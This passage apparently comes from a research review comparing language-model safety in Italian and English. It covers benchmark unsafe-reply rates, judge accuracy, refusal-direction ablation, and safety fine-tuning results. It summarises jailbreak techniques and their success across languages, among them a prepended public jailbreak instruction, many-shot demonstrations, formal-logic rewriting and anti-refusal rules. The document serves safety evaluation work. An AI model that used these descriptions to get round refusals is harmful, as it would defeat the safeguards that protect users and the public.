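| Gemma 2 9B | PolyRefuse | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | PolyRefuse | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | MultiJail | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | MultiJail | 57.1 | 55.2 |

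Llama 3.1 8B looks safer in Italian on M-ALERT and less safe on the other two sets, so the choice of prompts and judge seems to matter at least as much as the language. Some gaps are also very small. On PolyRefuse, the results for Llama 3.1 8B differ by about four replies out of 572. Friedrich and colleagues examined ten models in depth, and five were safer in Italian than in English.

The judge, Llama Guard 3, may be more accurate in one language than the other. Rizzi and colleagues tested it without further training on paired English and Italian data, and got F1 scores of 0.705 in English and 0.694 in Italian. It seldom flagged safe replies in either language, so most of its errors were missed unsafe replies. M-ALERT may therefore understate the unsafe rates in both languages, and by slightly more in Italian.

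Language can have a much larger effect than this. On PolyRefuse, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 29% of the harmful prompts in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Italian is much better represented in training data, and Deng and colleagues class it as a high-resource language, meaning it makes up more than 1% of a large public web crawl.

Wang and colleagues offer a reason why safety training in English carries over to other languages. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which they called the refusal direction. When they removed the English direction from a model's computations, compliance rose sharply in the other languages too, which suggests that the languages share one refusal mechanism. However, the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly in some languages than in others.

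Vicuna had no specific safety training, and it complied about as often in Italian as in English. Switching languages can't make such a model much less safe. If the six models in the Italian study had weak safety training, they might have done just as badly in English.

Llama 3 8B is the most useful case because it appears in both the Italian study and M-ALERT. It gave unsafe replies to only 4.5% of M-ALERT's plain Italian requests, but its rate in the Italian study was high even with the shortest prompts. Italian alone can't explain the difference, so the demonstrations, the prompt format or the choice of questions must account for most of it.

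### Did multilingual training protect Qwen?

Pernisi and colleagues draw one conclusion about language from their own data. They suggest that Qwen's multilingual design gives its models some protection, which is reflected in their low start and steep rise.

This is hard to establish from one family of models. Qwen also differs from Llama, Mistral and Gemma in its developer, pretraining data, safety training and chat template. Testing two Qwen models does not help much, since they share most of these features. The rise may also be steeper simply because a model that starts low has more room to rise.

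Results for other models give the suggestion little support. Aya 23 8B, which was built to work in 23 languages, was the least safe of the ten models in M-ALERT's main comparison, with unsafe replies to 37% of the Italian prompts and 31% of the English ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, a successor to one of the models in the Italian study, complied more often than Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 on PolyRefuse in both languages. Its English and Italian rates were equal, as one would expect if multilingual training narrows the gap between languages, but a model with a narrow gap can still have a high rate in both.

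Multilingual ability could even help the attacker, since a model that reads Italian well should learn more from Italian demonstrations. That ability might explain both Qwen's low start and its steep rise, but the Italian results can't separate these effects.

### Do the language and the attack add up?

A small gap on plain requests could still become a large one under attack. MultiJail gives the most direct evidence for Italian. Deng and colleagues placed a popular jailbreak instruction from a public website before each of their 315 questions. With this instruction, ChatGPT's unsafe response rate was 83% in Italian and 72% in English. GPT-4's was 44% in Italian and 28% in English, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

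It is less clear that the language and the instruction strengthen each other. In percentage points, GPT-4's Italian gap grew from 1.6 without the instruction to 16.2 with it. But rates close to zero have little room to differ, so it is worth comparing the odds as well:

odds = unsafe replies / all other replies

With the instruction, GPT-4's odds of giving an unsafe reply were 44.4/55.6 = 0.80 in Italian and 28.3/71.7 = 0.39 in English, so Italian roughly doubled them. Without the instruction, Italian multiplied the odds by about 2.7, but that figure comes from only eight unsafe replies in Italian and three in English. Measured in odds, Italian and the instruction each made GPT-4 less safe, and there is no sign that one amplified the other's effect. ChatGPT's results look similar.

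Deng and colleagues also left the instruction in English when the question was in Italian. When they translated the instruction too, ChatGPT's average rate over the nine non-English languages fell from 81% to 59%, below the English rate of 72%. They suspect the model understood the translated instruction less well. The rate fell least for high-resource languages, including Italian. Pernisi and colleagues used many-shot prompts entirely in Italian, so the fully translated version is the closer comparison.

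A pilot study from September 2026 suggests the opposite. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, 2026) tested the few-shot attack from *Involuntary In-Context Learning* on two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. Each model received 30 general harmful requests and 30 about financial crime, and had to answer in English, Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time in English. It succeeded less often in 11 of the 12 non-English conditions, and in the remaining one, the English rate used for comparison was already close to 100%.

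Addagada did not test Italian. Spanish is the closest to Italian of the four languages, and its success rates ranged from 62% to 90%. The prompt stayed in English and only the language of the answer changed, so the pilot does not show how a model reacts to harmful requests and demonstrations in another language. On the financial requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered in English despite the language instruction.

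The statistical case is also weaker than it looks. Addagada reports a probability of about 0.003 that 11 or more of 12 conditions would fall below English by chance. This calculation treats the 12 conditions as independent, but they share only four English baselines, so one English rate that was high by chance would make three comparisons look worse. On the general requests, the Spanish rates were below the English ones by only about two replies out of 30.

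### Compliance and usefulness

The two studies also count different things as a success. GPT-4 judged the MultiJail replies, and it marked a reply unsafe if it contained unsafe content or directly answered the harmful question. Addagada's judge also required the reply to be specific and actionable. The second kind of rate is the product of two others:

p(useful harmful reply) = p(comply) × p(useful | comply)

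Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model complies with 80% of requests in English and 85% in another language, and that 90% of the compliant replies are useful in English but only 70% in the other language. The model is less safe in the other language if we measure compliance, but less safe in English if we measure useful replies, which it gives to 72% of requests in English and about 60% in the other language.

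According to Addagada, much of the drop occurred because the attack had already overcome refusal in English, so a new language could add little compliance and made the answers worse.

Pernisi and colleagues judged whether models complied, so their rates are more like MultiJail's. If small models write worse Italian than English, judging usefulness instead would lower the Italian rates more than the English ones.

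But the judge is not the whole explanation. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, used the MultiJail judging instructions and still found some attacks weaker outside English. They tested two jailbreaks on six models in ten languages. One rewrites requests as formal logic, and the other surrounds them with rules that discourage refusal. On the 200 HarmBench requests, the attacks succeeded less often in Spanish than in English for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. Both exceptions involved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Atil and colleagues suggest that these attacks work better in languages a model knows well because it follows complicated prompts better in them.

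Models may have weaker safety training in Italian, which would lower C, the starting level in the power law for many-shot attacks. They may also have a poorer grasp of Italian, which would lower α, the speed of learning from demonstrations. The average Italian result would fit both changes, but the same models might show the same curve in English.

### Later work on safety in Italian

Rizzi and colleagues compared seven models built for or adapted to Italian, using 700 plain requests from BeaverTails-IT. Camoscio, which its developers released without safety training, was the least safe. The safest included Minerva, trained from scratch with a focus on Italian, and LLaMAntino 3, an adapted version of Llama 3 8B. Both gave unsafe replies about 4% to 7% of the time. The range suggests that developers' choices greatly affect safety within a single language, but this study did not test the models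 in English either.

Translation errors like those in BeaverTails-IT can remove the harmful meaning from a request, and a model that answers the resulting harmless question will look safe. Such errors probably affect the comparisons above only modestly. Human reviewers gave M-ALERT's Italian translations an average score of 0.94 out of 1. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate on plain non-English requests rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

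Marafatto and Navigli (2026) avoid translation in *Mind the Language Gap*. They collected Italian Wikipedia pages on sensitive topics and generated three questions in Italian for each page. Their labels distinguish correct refusals, safe and informative answers, unsafe answers, and ambiguous answers. This gives a better picture of how a model treats Italian users, but without matching English questions it can't show whether models are less safe in Italian.

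*AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) comes closest to answering that question for small open-weight models. Wu and Brandao tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families in English and Italian, and most were less safe in Italian. They then tried to close the gap with supervised fine-tuning. Training on English data alone sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Training on both languages repeatedly worked less well than other remedies. Changing the prompt was generally effective.

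Krasnodębska and colleagues got steadier results with a different method. They began with versions of Llama 3.1 from which others had removed the tendency to refuse, and trained them on pairs of replies in which the refusal was always the preferred one. By varying the languages of the training data, they made the kind of controlled comparison that the Qwen results lack. The unsafe response rates on their Italian test prompts, in per cent, were:

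| Languages in the training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| English only | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| The 11 others, without English | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| All 12 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Training on English data alone removed nearly all the unsafe replies in Italian. For the small model, adding the other languages made a difference of about six replies out of 1,400, though the full training set was 12 times as large. This is another reason to doubt that multilingual safety training explains the Qwen results, since the Qwen models in the Italian study were also small. But the training and test prompts came from the same process, so the rate of unsafe replies could be higher on unfamiliar requests.

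Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough for safety across languages. Their evidence comes mainly from languages with less training data. After English-only training, the 70B model still gave unsafe replies to 20% of the Slovenian prompts, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. They also write that training in all 12 was the safest option for both model sizes, but the 8B model's average rate of unsafe replies was 3.5% with all 12 languages and 2.5% with English only.

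A model that responds safely to plain requests may still be unsafe under attack. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, including Italian. Its average unsafe rate on plain non-English requests fell from 10% to 4%, but with the jailbreak instruction the rate was still 60%, down from 81%. None of these studies put Italian demonstrations in the prompt. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Italian many-shot test, with or without an English comparison.
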